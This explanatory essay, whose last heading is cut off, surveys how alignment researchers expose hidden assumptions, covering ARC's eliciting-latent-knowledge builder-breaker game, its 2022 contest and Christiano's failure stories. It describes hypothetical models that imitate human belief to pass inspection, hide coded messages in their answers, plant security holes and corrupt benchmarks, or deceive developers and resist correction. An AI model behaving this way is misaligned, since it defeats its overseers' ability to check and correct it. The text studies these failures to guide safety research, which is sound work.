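# Review practices for finding hidden assumptions in AI alignment proposals

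## What does it mean for a proposal to move its difficulty elsewhere?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems whose work people can no longer check. An alignment proposal is a plan for doing this, with a reason to expect it to work. Researchers publish proposals in papers, blog posts and sometimes comment threads, and other researchers then try to work out whether the reason holds. Some play games in which one person proposes a plan and another attacks it. Others search for the worst case, write out a plan's assumptions, imagine that the plan has already failed, or split a safety argument into separate claims. All these practices are meant to keep researchers from accepting a plan as a solution when its hardest part is hidden in a premise nobody has examined.

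Three training methods come up often in this literature. In training from human feedback, people pick the better of two outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In amplification, a human works with AI assistants, usually by breaking a hard question into easier ones, and developers use the resulting judgments to train a stronger AI. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that the judge will recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

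Each method's safety argument depends on a load-bearing assumption, a premise that must be true for the argument to hold. Human feedback needs raters who can tell good outputs from bad ones. Amplification needs hard judgments that break down into easier ones, and debate needs the true side to have an advantage.

### Relocation and honest reduction

A proposal relocates its difficulty when it relies on a premise or component that is as hard to obtain as a solution to the original problem. A crude example would be a plan to make a model honest by having a perfectly informed overseer grade its answers. Real cases are harder to spot because the new mechanism is interesting and readers focus on it.

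Moving a difficulty is not a fault in itself, and cryptographers do it on purpose. Michael Rabin showed in 1979 that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor large numbers. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the result is still useful because the assumption is explicit and mathematicians have tried to refute it for a very long time. Similarly, an alignment proposal moves its difficulty honestly when it states the new problem openly and that problem is easier than the old one, or at least testable.

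One contributor to *leogao's shortform*, a running thread of notes on the Alignment Forum, points out that a developer can make the problem easier by demanding a property strictly stronger than alignment, if that property is easier to verify. The same contributor adds that this has a limit, because even with a mathematical proof, somebody has to choose which theorem to prove and argue that it makes the approach sound. People can get that argument wrong, so a difficulty can go unnoticed in the step from theorem to safety, as it can anywhere else.

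### The inspection plan

Suppose a developer trains a capable model and follows a plan to inspect it before deployment. Researchers with AI assistants work out which of the model's internal quantities represent which things in the world, compare those quantities with the model's answers, and certify that the answers are honest. The developer deploys only models that pass. These steps resemble work that people already do, and there is a decent reason to hope the plan would work, since a lie ought to leave some trace in the model's internals.

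The illustration simplifies a real exchange from 2022 about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. A participant had sent a rough idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the research group that Paul Christiano led. The worry was that a model trained hard enough might think in concepts that humans do not have. The participant suggested adding a term to the training objective that scored a model higher the more easily people doing "digital neuroscience" could understand its internals. A model with recognisable neurons for diamonds and robbers would score higher on this term than one whose neurons nobody could identify.

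One answer was that the best model for predicting the world might be incomprehensible, in which case a developer who insisted on human concepts would lose to one who did not. The participant asked why this didn't rule out every other approach too, since they all add costs. The reply distinguished the part of the system that predicts the world from the part that answers questions about it. If the answering part costs about 10 percent as much to train as the predicting part, doubling its cost raises that figure only to 20 percent. Forcing the predicting part to use human concepts might cost far more.

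Christiano's own answer challenged the plan's premise. If the objective only rewards internals that look interesting, training will produce neurons that look interesting but have nothing to do with the computation. If researchers choose a concrete definition of interpretability now, he expected that counterexamples would be easy to construct. If the plan instead relies on the ingenuity of the digital neuroscientists, the counterexample is that "they don't think of anything clever". He allowed that the proposal might work if the neuroscientists or their definitions were good enough, but wrote that "the magic is mostly being done" in that case by the interpretability progress that the plan assumes.

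He also said that in the hard case, where the most efficient way of thinking is alien to people, a defender would have to show that for any such model there is a human-comprehensible one of similar complexity with the same behaviour. This is a large improvement on the original sketch, because it gives researchers a definite claim to argue about. But the inspection plan is not yet a reduction of the problem to an easier one, because nobody has shown that this claim is easier to establish than the honesty the plan was supposed to deliver.

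Recent interpretability work doesn't settle the question either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project in which researchers steered Anthropic's model Sonnet effectively despite a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. Their best method used a steering vector (a direction added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour) derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but it doesn't show that inspectors could certify a model as honest, because for that they must be confident that they have not missed anything that matters.

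### Hard according to whom?

Christiano could identify the step to which the sketch had moved its difficulty because he had a view about which step was hard. Someone who expected interpretability to be solved within a few years would have considered the same sketch nearly finished. Every charge that a proposal moves its difficulty elsewhere depends in this way on the critic's view of what is hard. This is easiest to see when one critic applies a single view of the difficulty to a whole field.

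In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined whether more than a dozen approaches dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn. This is the point at which a system's abilities start to generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. He usually compares it to human evolution, in which natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans went on to invent birth control.

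Soares makes this charge against a plan he paraphrases as training AI systems to be truthful and then asking them whether they are plotting anything. He compares it with a task he considers simpler, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define, because it is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, yet he thinks we still have basically no idea how to keep a highly capable system pointed at it. Truth is harder to define, because the definition depends on the operators' state of mind and on what counts as manipulation. A plan that starts from a reliably truthful AI therefore has to solve the diamond problem with a more difficult concept in place of diamond.

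Soares endorses interpretability work, but thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the turn, the system's architecture happened to be easy to aim at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do the aiming. He doubts all three conditions, and the inspection plan needs at least the first to hold.

By Soares's rough count, nine or more approaches either assumed the key problems away or hoped to avoid them, and four or five might help with the core difficulty if they succeeded. The larger group combines approaches that should be judged differently. It includes Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow AI services instead of one general system, which Soares describes as an attempt to avoid the problem. A plan that openly avoids a difficulty may well fail, but the difficulty is not hidden in one of its premises.

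The people he criticised disputed different things. One of the researchers behind the truthful AI work replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part, and rejected "the charge of missing the point". A co-author quoted their paper, which said that work on truthfulness would probably run into many of the difficulties that alignment researchers had already identified. On that evidence, the charge that the proposal moved its difficulty elsewhere fails, at least against the published version, because the paper stated the difficulty openly.

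Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he favours don't engage much with a sharp left turn, but said he thinks one unlikely. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 percent. Christiano objected that the hard problem itself was too vague to use. He said that ARC writes down particular ways a system's abilities might generalise, such as a causal model that holds up in new settings or longer chains of valid deduction, and asks whether a given alignment method would generalise along with them. He knew of no approach that survived the ordinary concrete objections and then failed because of a sharp left turn. John Wentworth, whose own research Soares had rated among the more promising, replied that stating the problem concretely may be the hard part, in which case a reviewer who waits for concrete failures will miss it. Christiano and Wentworth both seem partly right, since a reviewer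 can sense a real bottleneck long before being able to describe it, but a proposer can't do much with an objection that never becomes specific.

One commenter also objected to the review's method. Soares wrote most of it as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, warned that he was probably misunderstanding them, and did not check most of the dialogues with them because checking had delayed publication. The commenter replied that a critic should quote what people have actually published. Without the text of the plan, readers cannot tell whether a premise is missing from the proposal or only from the paraphrase.

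A reviewer who says that a proposal moves its difficulty elsewhere is making two claims, and does better to write them down separately. The first is that the plan depends on a certain premise, and the second is that this premise is as hard to secure as the original goal. Shah more or less granted that his plans depend on there being no sharp left turn, but disagreed about whether to worry.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, asks which of the problems people originally expected have appeared. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that this is little evidence about the hard cases. In his view, the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers had not really arisen by late 2025, because people could still read what a model had done and judge it. The problem of models that behave well for the wrong reasons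 had arisen, but in an easy form. In early 2024 he had named three ways this second problem could become catastrophic and given a probability for each.

| Source of misalignment | Hubinger's estimate, early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning to predict text) alone | 5–10% | Down to 1–5%; mostly not a problem so far |
| Further training that selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Seen in practice, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
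| Extensive training on long tasks that reward gaining influence | 20–25% | Barely encountered; still the most worrying |

If Hubinger is right, a proposal can have an excellent record on existing models while the assumption it depends on remains untested, because that assumption is about situations in which nobody can check the answer. A commenter disagreed, arguing that each aligned model can help supervise a successor that is only slightly smarter, so the untested step stays small. Hubinger replied that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next widens each time, and that a misaligned model could sabotage the research used to align its successor. The commenter's plan therefore depends on the size of the gap between models, which people can at least try to measure.

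Hubinger is more hopeful than Soares about the inspection plan's central premise. He argues that a more capable model can pretend to be aligned more convincingly in a test, but it is not clear that it gets better at not thinking about the pretense. He therefore sees no fundamental reason why looking inside a model must get harder with scale. Two informed reviewers could disagree about whether the same plan had moved its difficulty elsewhere.

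### What to record about a case

Three terms help reviewers agree on a record of what happened, even when they disagree about difficulty. Adoption is the point at which a team commits research, training or deployment to a proposal. A catch is a written statement, made before adoption, of the assumption that later proved to hold the difficulty. A reviewer's warning can therefore only be counted as a catch in hindsight. Delay is the time between a proposal's publication and the first clear written statement of the assumption it depends on.

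For every case, four facts are worth recording:

- when the proposal appeared
- when somebody named the assumption
- which practice led them to it
- what changed as a result

The digital-neuroscience idea appeared in public in 2022, and Christiano named its assumption in the same discussion by asking for a case in which the plan would fail. As far as the exchange shows, little changed afterward. He invited more concrete versions of the idea, which the participant who proposed it had called a stub. Christiano's comment isn't yet a catch in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that the interpretability premise fails. The participant had first sent the idea to ARC privately, and ARC had replied that its existing counterexamples were meant to cover it. The public record exists only because the participant posted the idea anyway.

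Most ideas abandoned in private leave no such record, which is one reason to distrust any tally of published cases. ARC's contest for ELK proposals shows some of this filtering. It opened in January 2022, according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022). Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, new submissions were eligible for a prize only if they addressed the counterexamples already in the comments. Anyone who gave up on an idea after reading a counterexample had benefited from review, but no count of submissions will include them. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*, and chose not to post them all. Instead, it described the main families, which covered about 90 percent of the entries.

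A worse gap in the opposite direction is that a proposal whose bad premise nobody has found looks like a sound proposal, so it never enters a collection of relocated difficulties. Published cases can show that a practice can find an assumption, and roughly how it did so, but they can't give a success rate because most misses go unnoticed. Measured delays can be too long, because private criticism often comes before the first public statement, or too short, because the average leaves out assumptions that nobody has found yet. A controlled comparison, with reviewers assigned to different practices and given the same proposals, would avoid many of these problems, but no such study of alignment proposals is known.

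## How does a builder-breaker game expose an assumption?

When Christiano answered the digital-neuroscience sketch by looking for a case in which it would fail, he was following a routine that ARC had already published. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train a model, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which that training goes wrong. A round goes like this:

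1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a simplified world with just enough detail to work out what the strategy would do there.
3. The builder describes the model that training ought to find in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that training could find instead.
5. The builder argues that the breaker's case is implausible, if necessary by asking for more detail until something in it turns out to be inconsistent.

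If the builder's defence works, the breaker has to come up with another case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. To win, the breaker must show that the model gave a plainly wrong answer even though it understood the question and knew the answer was wrong. Both players can leave details vague as long as they could fill them in if asked, much as a mathematician leaves routine steps out of a proof.

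### The diamond in the vault

ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical defences. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. Humans rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. If one of them swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, the footage can look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

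The predictor must in some sense have worked out that the swap would happen, because it predicted the footage correctly. So the builder adds a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The obvious first strategy is to have humans answer questions about scenes simple enough for them to be sure what happened, then train the reporter on those answers. The builder hopes the reporter will also be honest about scenes that humans can't follow.

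The breaker now has to specify how the predictor and the humans reason. Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets for both. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, each showing that one variable depends directly on another. Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate probabilities for the rest. The humans' net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

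The builder wants training to find a direct translator, a reporter that works out the human's variables from the predictor's, in this case by searching the points in space for the diamond. The breaker offers the human simulator as a counterexample. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and infers what a human who saw them would believe. Humans were right about every scene in the training data, so both reporters give the same answers there and have the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). They differ only when something has happened that humans can't see. If someone has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the training data also contained human mistakes, the problem would be worse, because the simulator would copy them and get a lower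 loss than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a strategy meant to work however the model thinks has to work if the model is a Bayes net, even though they don't expect real models to be Bayes nets. They also argue that it would be strange if a messier model made honesty easier. Whether a counterexample also has to be likely is a separate dispute.

The builder's strategy assumed, without mentioning imitation, that training would produce a model that translates rather than one that imitates when both fit the data equally well. The breaker exposed this assumption by describing an imitating model that did everything the builder had asked for.

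### Trying to fix the data

The builder next proposes finding training data on which the two reporters disagree. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans who are watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it.

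The breaker replies with a more diligent simulator that checks all hundred weaknesses before answering. This simulator does as well as the direct translator on any tampering a human operator could devise. It fails when the AI exploits a fact no human knows, such as one about transistors that lets the AI corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The builder had assumed that tampering by humans would be a good enough sample of tampering by the AI.

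AI assistants could perhaps teach humans about transistors. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues grant that debate and amplification produce honest and capable assistants, and look for a failure that remains. They find that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its loss, may acquire knowledge with less compute than any process that also explains the knowledge to people. They compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the model that explains could easily take much more compute. If compute were limited, the assistants would then leave humans ignorant of some things that the predictor has learned, and the human simulator would return, this time simulating better-informed humans.

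This counterexample depends on ARC's own requirement that a solution cost only slightly more than training the unsafe model. It might not defeat the plan if a developer were prepared to spend far more. Whether a plan relies on a premise therefore depends partly on what the builder has promised, so a breaker needs to know the promise before attacking the plan.

Another strategy, imitative generalisation, skips the teaching and searches directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that would best let people predict the footage. But the best net may have no variable for the diamond, and a human using it could no longer answer the question. By this point Christiano and colleagues had concluded that none of their ideas for better data was enough, and they turned to the internal structure of the reporter.

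### Penalising the dishonest reporter

A regulariser is an extra term in the training objective that penalises some property of the model itself. If *L* is the loss on the questions and *R* is the penalty, training minimises *L* + *R*. Both reporters have the same *L*, so training favours the one with the smaller *R*.

Penalising complexity is a natural approach because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human's. Let *H* be the complexity of the simulator and *T*(*n*) the complexity of a translator for a predictor with *n* variables. The penalty selects the translator as long as *T*(*n*) < *H*. But *H* depends only on the human's Bayes net and stays fixed, while *T*(*n*) can grow with the predictor. The dictionary needs only a short entry for how many people are in a room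 if the predictor represents the room as rigid objects, but the entry may have to be much longer if the predictor uses atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example can't scale forever, but they see no obvious limit on how complicated translation could become in general. So the breaker picks an *n* for which *T*(*n*) > *H*, and training selects the simulator.

The premise here is that human concepts stay easy to find inside a model as it grows. The inspection plan relies on the same premise, since its researchers have to work out what the model's internal quantities represent.

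Another regulariser uses the order in which the predictor works things out. If a robber steals the diamond, the predictor can register the theft before it has calculated the final footage. The direct translator can answer at that point, but the simulator has to wait for the footage, so the builder penalises reporters for using information that the predictor computes late. The breaker responds with a robber who first tampers with the camera, so skilfully that no human will ever notice, and then steals the diamond only if the theft will go undetected. Once the robber tampers with the camera, humans are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may or may not be stolen. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer earlier than the direct translator. This counterexample exposes the builder's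 assumption that the predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out what humans will believe.

One round was less decisive. Penalising the reporter's computing time might favour the direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's work. The breaker's reply works only if the simulator's own inference is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that cleverly chosen questions would make it hard, and they left that strategy open for further research.

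### The breaker's general move

Most of these counterexamples come from supposing that you "get what you train for", as ARC put it in its contest rules. The breaker imagines a model that chooses its outputs to minimise whatever loss function the builder proposes, and asks whether the builder would be happy with the result. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the plan is safe even if it does.

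The breaker can easily apply this move to the inspection plan. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes is in effect training it for the inspectors' approval. The breaker can suppose that researchers have found an internal quantity, labelled it "the diamond is in the room", and checked it on every scene they understand, but that it actually tracks whether a human would believe the diamond is in the room. The model's answers match its internals, so it passes. The plan therefore assumes that researchers can distinguish a representation of the truth from a representation of human belief, even when they can't check the truth themselves. This premise is more useful than "interpretability has to be good enough" because somebody could try to test it by building a small model that contains both representations and seeing whether inspectors can tell them apart.

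Builders can also defend a strategy by stating an assumption, which gives the breaker a specific claim to attack. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021), Christiano considers asking an AI to design an experiment that would reveal whether anybody has tampered with the vault. One problem is that the experiment could itself tamper with an untouched vault and so produce convincing signs of trouble. The builder might reply that revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than creating new tampering.

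Christiano describes a case in which the builder's assumption is false. If the AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering, revealing the damage takes *N* steps. A quick job of 200 steps takes only 10 to reveal, so the assumption holds. But 2,100 steps of tampering take 200 to reveal, as many as a quick job on an untouched vault would take. (Christiano puts the danger point at 1,100 steps, which looks like a slip, since his formula gives only 100 steps to reveal that much tampering.) Beyond that point, a vault that has been tampered with looks safer than an untouched one. He claims only that such a case is possible, and leaves it to the builder to show that it isn't.

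### Opponents or partners?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, prefers to think of the game as cooperative. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he argues that both players are trying to find out which plans could work, with the breaker mainly guarding against accepting a plan that would fail and the builder against rejecting one that could succeed.

Demski gives the breaker two jobs. One is to challenge a stated assumption by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The other is to find a case in which every stated assumption holds and the outcome is still bad. This second job exposes hidden premises, because the builder must respond by repairing the argument or writing down a further assumption that excludes the case. If the breaker's case merely seems unlikely, the builder can say so, but must state that as an assumption too.

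He wants plans to rest on few assumptions, since each is a way for the plan to fail. He also suggests counting how many assumptions could be false before the safety argument fails. For example, if three separate arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, any one assumption can be false and the argument that doesn't use it still holds. He warns that weak arguments can easily inflate this count.

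His advice to breakers is to attack a proposal's central idea, so that a single counterexample rules out as many similar proposals as possible. The human simulator is a good example because it threatens any strategy that relies on human judgments about what happened. Demski finds a fiddly technical objection encouraging, because a breaker who thought the whole approach was doomed should have produced a broader counterexample.

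The researcher TurnTrout objected in the comments that the game pushes people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose a developer rewards an AI for approaching diamonds. A breaker points out that the AI might learn to pursue the reward signal itself, and the players abandon simple reward training for some elaborate alternative. TurnTrout would rather investigate, partly by experiment, the conditions under which the AI would learn the wrong goal. Demski replied that builders can use such arguments and experiments in their defence, although he doubted that observations of present systems would carry over to far more capable ones. TurnTrout then accepted that the complaint was about how people had tended to play the game, and that Demski's version might be productive.

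Their discussion then resembled a round of the game. Demski suggested that a large enough network would contain, by chance, a part that already models its own training process. TurnTrout expected training to favour simpler features. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process would basically solve the problem of deceptive AI for him, but that nobody had found one. TurnTrout answered that the plan didn't need such a strong claim, because the AI might well model its training eventually, as long as simpler features had formed first and were steering what it learned. The discussion had narrowed a general worry about reward training to a disagreement about the order in which a network learns things, which researchers can at least study.

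### The 2022 contest

ARC's prize contest let many other people play the game. A proposal earned $5,000 if it forced the breaker to add something new to the test case. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or needed a new idea to break.

To make the standard clear, ARC condensed its counterexamples into a list of features that the hardest cases could have. For example, the predictor's Bayes net could be arbitrarily large, and a model might predict what a human will believe before it can determine the truth. Entrants had to show that their strategy worked in a world with all these features, or argue that some of them were impossible. Each feature contradicts an assumption that an earlier builder had relied on, so entrants started with a record of where previous strategies had failed.

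ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the opening round, with eight people sharing $70,000. The whole contest drew 197 entries. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, about one for every six entries. It also gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000.

The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. ARC credits sixteen individuals or teams with versions of it. Honest answers ought to be useful, but the breaker points out that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, which the second AI would learn to read. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so proposals defeated by this counterexample received only an honourable mention.

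Better versions restricted the wording and checked that the answers were consistent with one another. The breaker can defeat these only by assuming there are facts that humans can't check and that have little bearing on anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter can then encode its message in invented claims about those facts. ARC counted the existence of such facts as a substantive extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it, so a proposal could win even though ARC had a counterexample to it.

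Five other ideas also won prizes. ARC supplied the counterexamples, and the premises in the last column follow from them.

| Idea | ARC's counterexample | Premise that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes | The predictor stores sentences, and inserting "not" is a tiny change | Similar internal states represent similar situations |
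| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can use | It sometimes takes less information to tell what a human will believe than what is true | The truth is the easier thing to read off |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor works out what a human would believe and stores that | A compact summary preserves the truth |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then check whether its other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the edit and treats it as a coded instruction to tell a different story | Edits affect the answers only through the facts they change |
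| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor develops a second, unrelated way of predicting | Predictors change smoothly enough for an honest reporter to keep up |

ARC grouped the entries into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. It said that most entries explored approaches it had also considered, and that they converged more than it had expected. This is decent evidence that the builder's side of the game is repeatable, and that a well-chosen counterexample can defeat a whole group of proposals at once, as Demski recommends. But some of the convergence must come from the instructions, because everyone had the same report to read and ARC warned in the rules that it doubted better data alone could solve the problem.

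The contest is much weaker evidence about breaking. Entrants could supply counterexamples, but ARC wrote the rules, decided which counterexamples counted and judged the results. ARC acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it said that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. Testing whether different breakers expose the same premise would require giving several of them the same proposals separately and comparing what they wrote. The contest also can't show how many proposals would have failed in practice, because a counterexample on paper shows only that a proposal could fail.

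Participants' accounts suggest that people can learn the game fairly quickly. Karnofsky, who would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours. He wasn't excited about his proposals as solutions, but felt that he had come to understand the problem. One experienced alignment researcher spent about five hours learning the report and another hour producing a proposal and its counterexample. Someone who worked at ARC considered about 30 hours a good result for a technically trained newcomer, and expected many established researchers to need less than one hour. A machine-learning engineer thought of two strategies in two hours of reading, had no counterexample to either, and wondered what they had misunderstood. These people chose to comment, so their times are probably not typical, but the engineer's experience suggests that proposing a strategy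 is easier than finding a counterexample to it.

Another participant later wrote that most of the benefit came from seeing the builder-breaker method in action, and recalled a lot of confusion about how ELK fitted into a larger plan. People asked whether ELK depended on somebody having already built a superintelligent predictor that had not seized power, and whether the reporter would also have to be superintelligent. These questions are about premises of the ELK problem that builder and breaker both take for granted while they argue about reporters. Demski recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem for a while before choosing a part of it, and this confusion is a good reason to do so.

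### What became of ARC's hopes

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to be well on the way to solving ELK by the end of 2022, or at least to understand why it was so difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the state of the problem. After the contest an ARC researcher still thought they were on track, and put the chance of a complete solution at about a third.

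ARC changed its approach by the end of 2022. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) proposed finding an explanation of why the predicted footage normally shows a diamond, and checking whether the same explanation applies to each new prediction. If the footage looks right for some other reason, the developer should be suspicious. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of the approaches in the original report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

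By 2025 ARC had set a more concrete goal in *Competing with sampling*, which was to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for the catastrophe to turn up in random tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. All three occur together with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so a developer who only ran the model would need around 10¹⁸ tests to measure the risk. A developer who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results. ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing in the same time. By 2026 it had an algorithm that beats random testing on average for simple networks with random weights, which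 are very different from trained language models.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea closest to the original ELK problem, has done less well. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of ARC's researchers writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". On this evidence, ARC did not make the progress on ELK it had hoped for by the end of 2022, but its published rounds showed why many plausible strategies were inadequate.

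In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) states two assumptions behind the current programme. The first is that every surprising regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, and he gives that less than even odds. The second assumption closely resembles the premise that the AlphaFold counterexample exposed in 2021, when the builder needed explaining to be little harder than predicting. An important difference is that ARC no longer requires humans to understand the explanation, only that an algorithm can use it.

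Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10 percent. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has also started a new contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve ARC's estimation algorithms for random networks. The error in an estimate can be measured, so the judges should have much less to argue about than in 2022.

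## How far-fetched may a counterexample be?

A builder's last defence in ARC's game is to call the breaker's case implausible, so the outcome can depend on how strange a case the breaker may use. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, had already set a very permissive standard. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He rejects a training algorithm if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces such an AI, or in which developers who use it fall behind those who don't. The story may be unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what people know about the world.

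Most methods for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on facts that nobody has established yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work no matter how those facts turned out. He guessed a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding one for which nobody could think of a plausible failure. Otherwise, he expected to learn about some hard cases, which are simple situations where misalignment looks unavoidable.

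He argued that this higher bar could make research faster, because one way for an algorithm to fail is easier to think of than a full account of how it behaves. A commenter compared the method to a technique from programming-language research. The goal is to find a proposal *x* that is safe in every plausible world *y*, and the search goes like this:

1. Choose a proposal and start an empty list of worlds.
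2. Look for a plausible world in which the proposal fails, and stop if there is none.
3. Add that world to the list.
4. Find a proposal that is safe in every world on the list, then return to step 2.

Researchers have to decide which worlds are plausible, though they never have to consider all proposals and all worlds at once. No proposal survives if they admit too many worlds. If they admit too few, the surviving proposal may depend on a premise that they never tested.

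### Three stories of failure

Christiano applies his rule to three methods, each meant to repair the one before. He begins with human feedback, in a set-up much like ARC's vault. The AI forecasts what its cameras would show and searches for plans whose footage people would rate highly. In the failure story, some plans gain influence in ways that the AI can foresee but no person would notice. The AI uses this influence to show the cameras a fiction, which can look better than any real outcome, so the search selects these plans.

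He then adds details to see whether the story still makes sense. For example, an AI designing a computing cluster might set some configuration files to create a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The benchmarks developers use to judge the cluster end up corrupted in the AI's favour. Christiano thinks this kind of failure is pretty likely eventually, but far from certain and perhaps a long way off. He rejects human feedback anyway, because it relies on the premise that people can see what is wrong with a plan by watching its predicted results.

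AI assistants might point out what the raters miss, as in amplification and debate. In an earlier piece, *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano looked for a story that would defeat all such methods. In it, an AI learns physics from a huge number of videos, with gradient descent trying out many possible physical models. The model it finds can predict both the footage and off-screen events, including what code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else can supply them.

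The assistants can't reconstruct this knowledge. The search that produced it was much larger than anything the trained AI can do while answering a question, and there were too many intermediate results to store in its weights. So there seems to be no way to split the search into pieces and delegate them. Developers who refuse to use the physical model lose to those who use it, but using it may produce a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras. This counterexample exposes the premise that assistants working in small steps can recover whatever a model has learned. The AlphaFold counterexample in the ELK report challenges almost the same premise.

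Imitative generalisation, the search for a model of the world that lets people predict the data themselves, is Christiano's attempt to get around this. The search favours models that a person finds plausible as well as useful for prediction. If *Z* is a candidate set of facts and *D* is the videos, they want the *Z* that maximises

log P(*Z*) + log P(*D* | *Z*).

In the failure story, the best *Z* describes the world as atoms and reads the video data off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Adding facts about which atoms make up a camera or a burglar would make *Z* longer, and therefore less probable, without improving the predictions. The first term would fall and the second would stay the same, so the search discards these facts. People are left with a model that predicts every pixel, but they can't use it to find out whether a burglar's hand is on the camera. The method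 depended on the assumption that whatever helps people predict the data will also help them learn what they want to know.

Christiano then finds that his own story is inconsistent, because it requires a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer running the simulation, which nobody can run. This removes the counterexample to imitative generalisation, but he can revise the story so that the AI models some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way and still uses concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or alien and simpler. Including facts about human concepts then has a drawback and no benefit, as before. He finds no contradiction in this version, so he returns to improving or replacing the algorithm.

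So the breaker's work needs checking too, because the original story would have been grounds for rejecting a method over something impossible. The story was still useful, because the premise it exposed remained after Christiano dropped the atoms.

One commenter noticed another gap in the story. It ends with people who can't answer their own questions, which isn't yet egregious misalignment. They would probably notice the problem and send the AI back to search for a better model. To close the gap, the breaker has to explain why developers couldn't tell correct high-level facts from merely convincing ones. One explanation is that the AI acts like the human simulator in the ELK report, which gives the answers people expect.

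### When is a failure story good enough?

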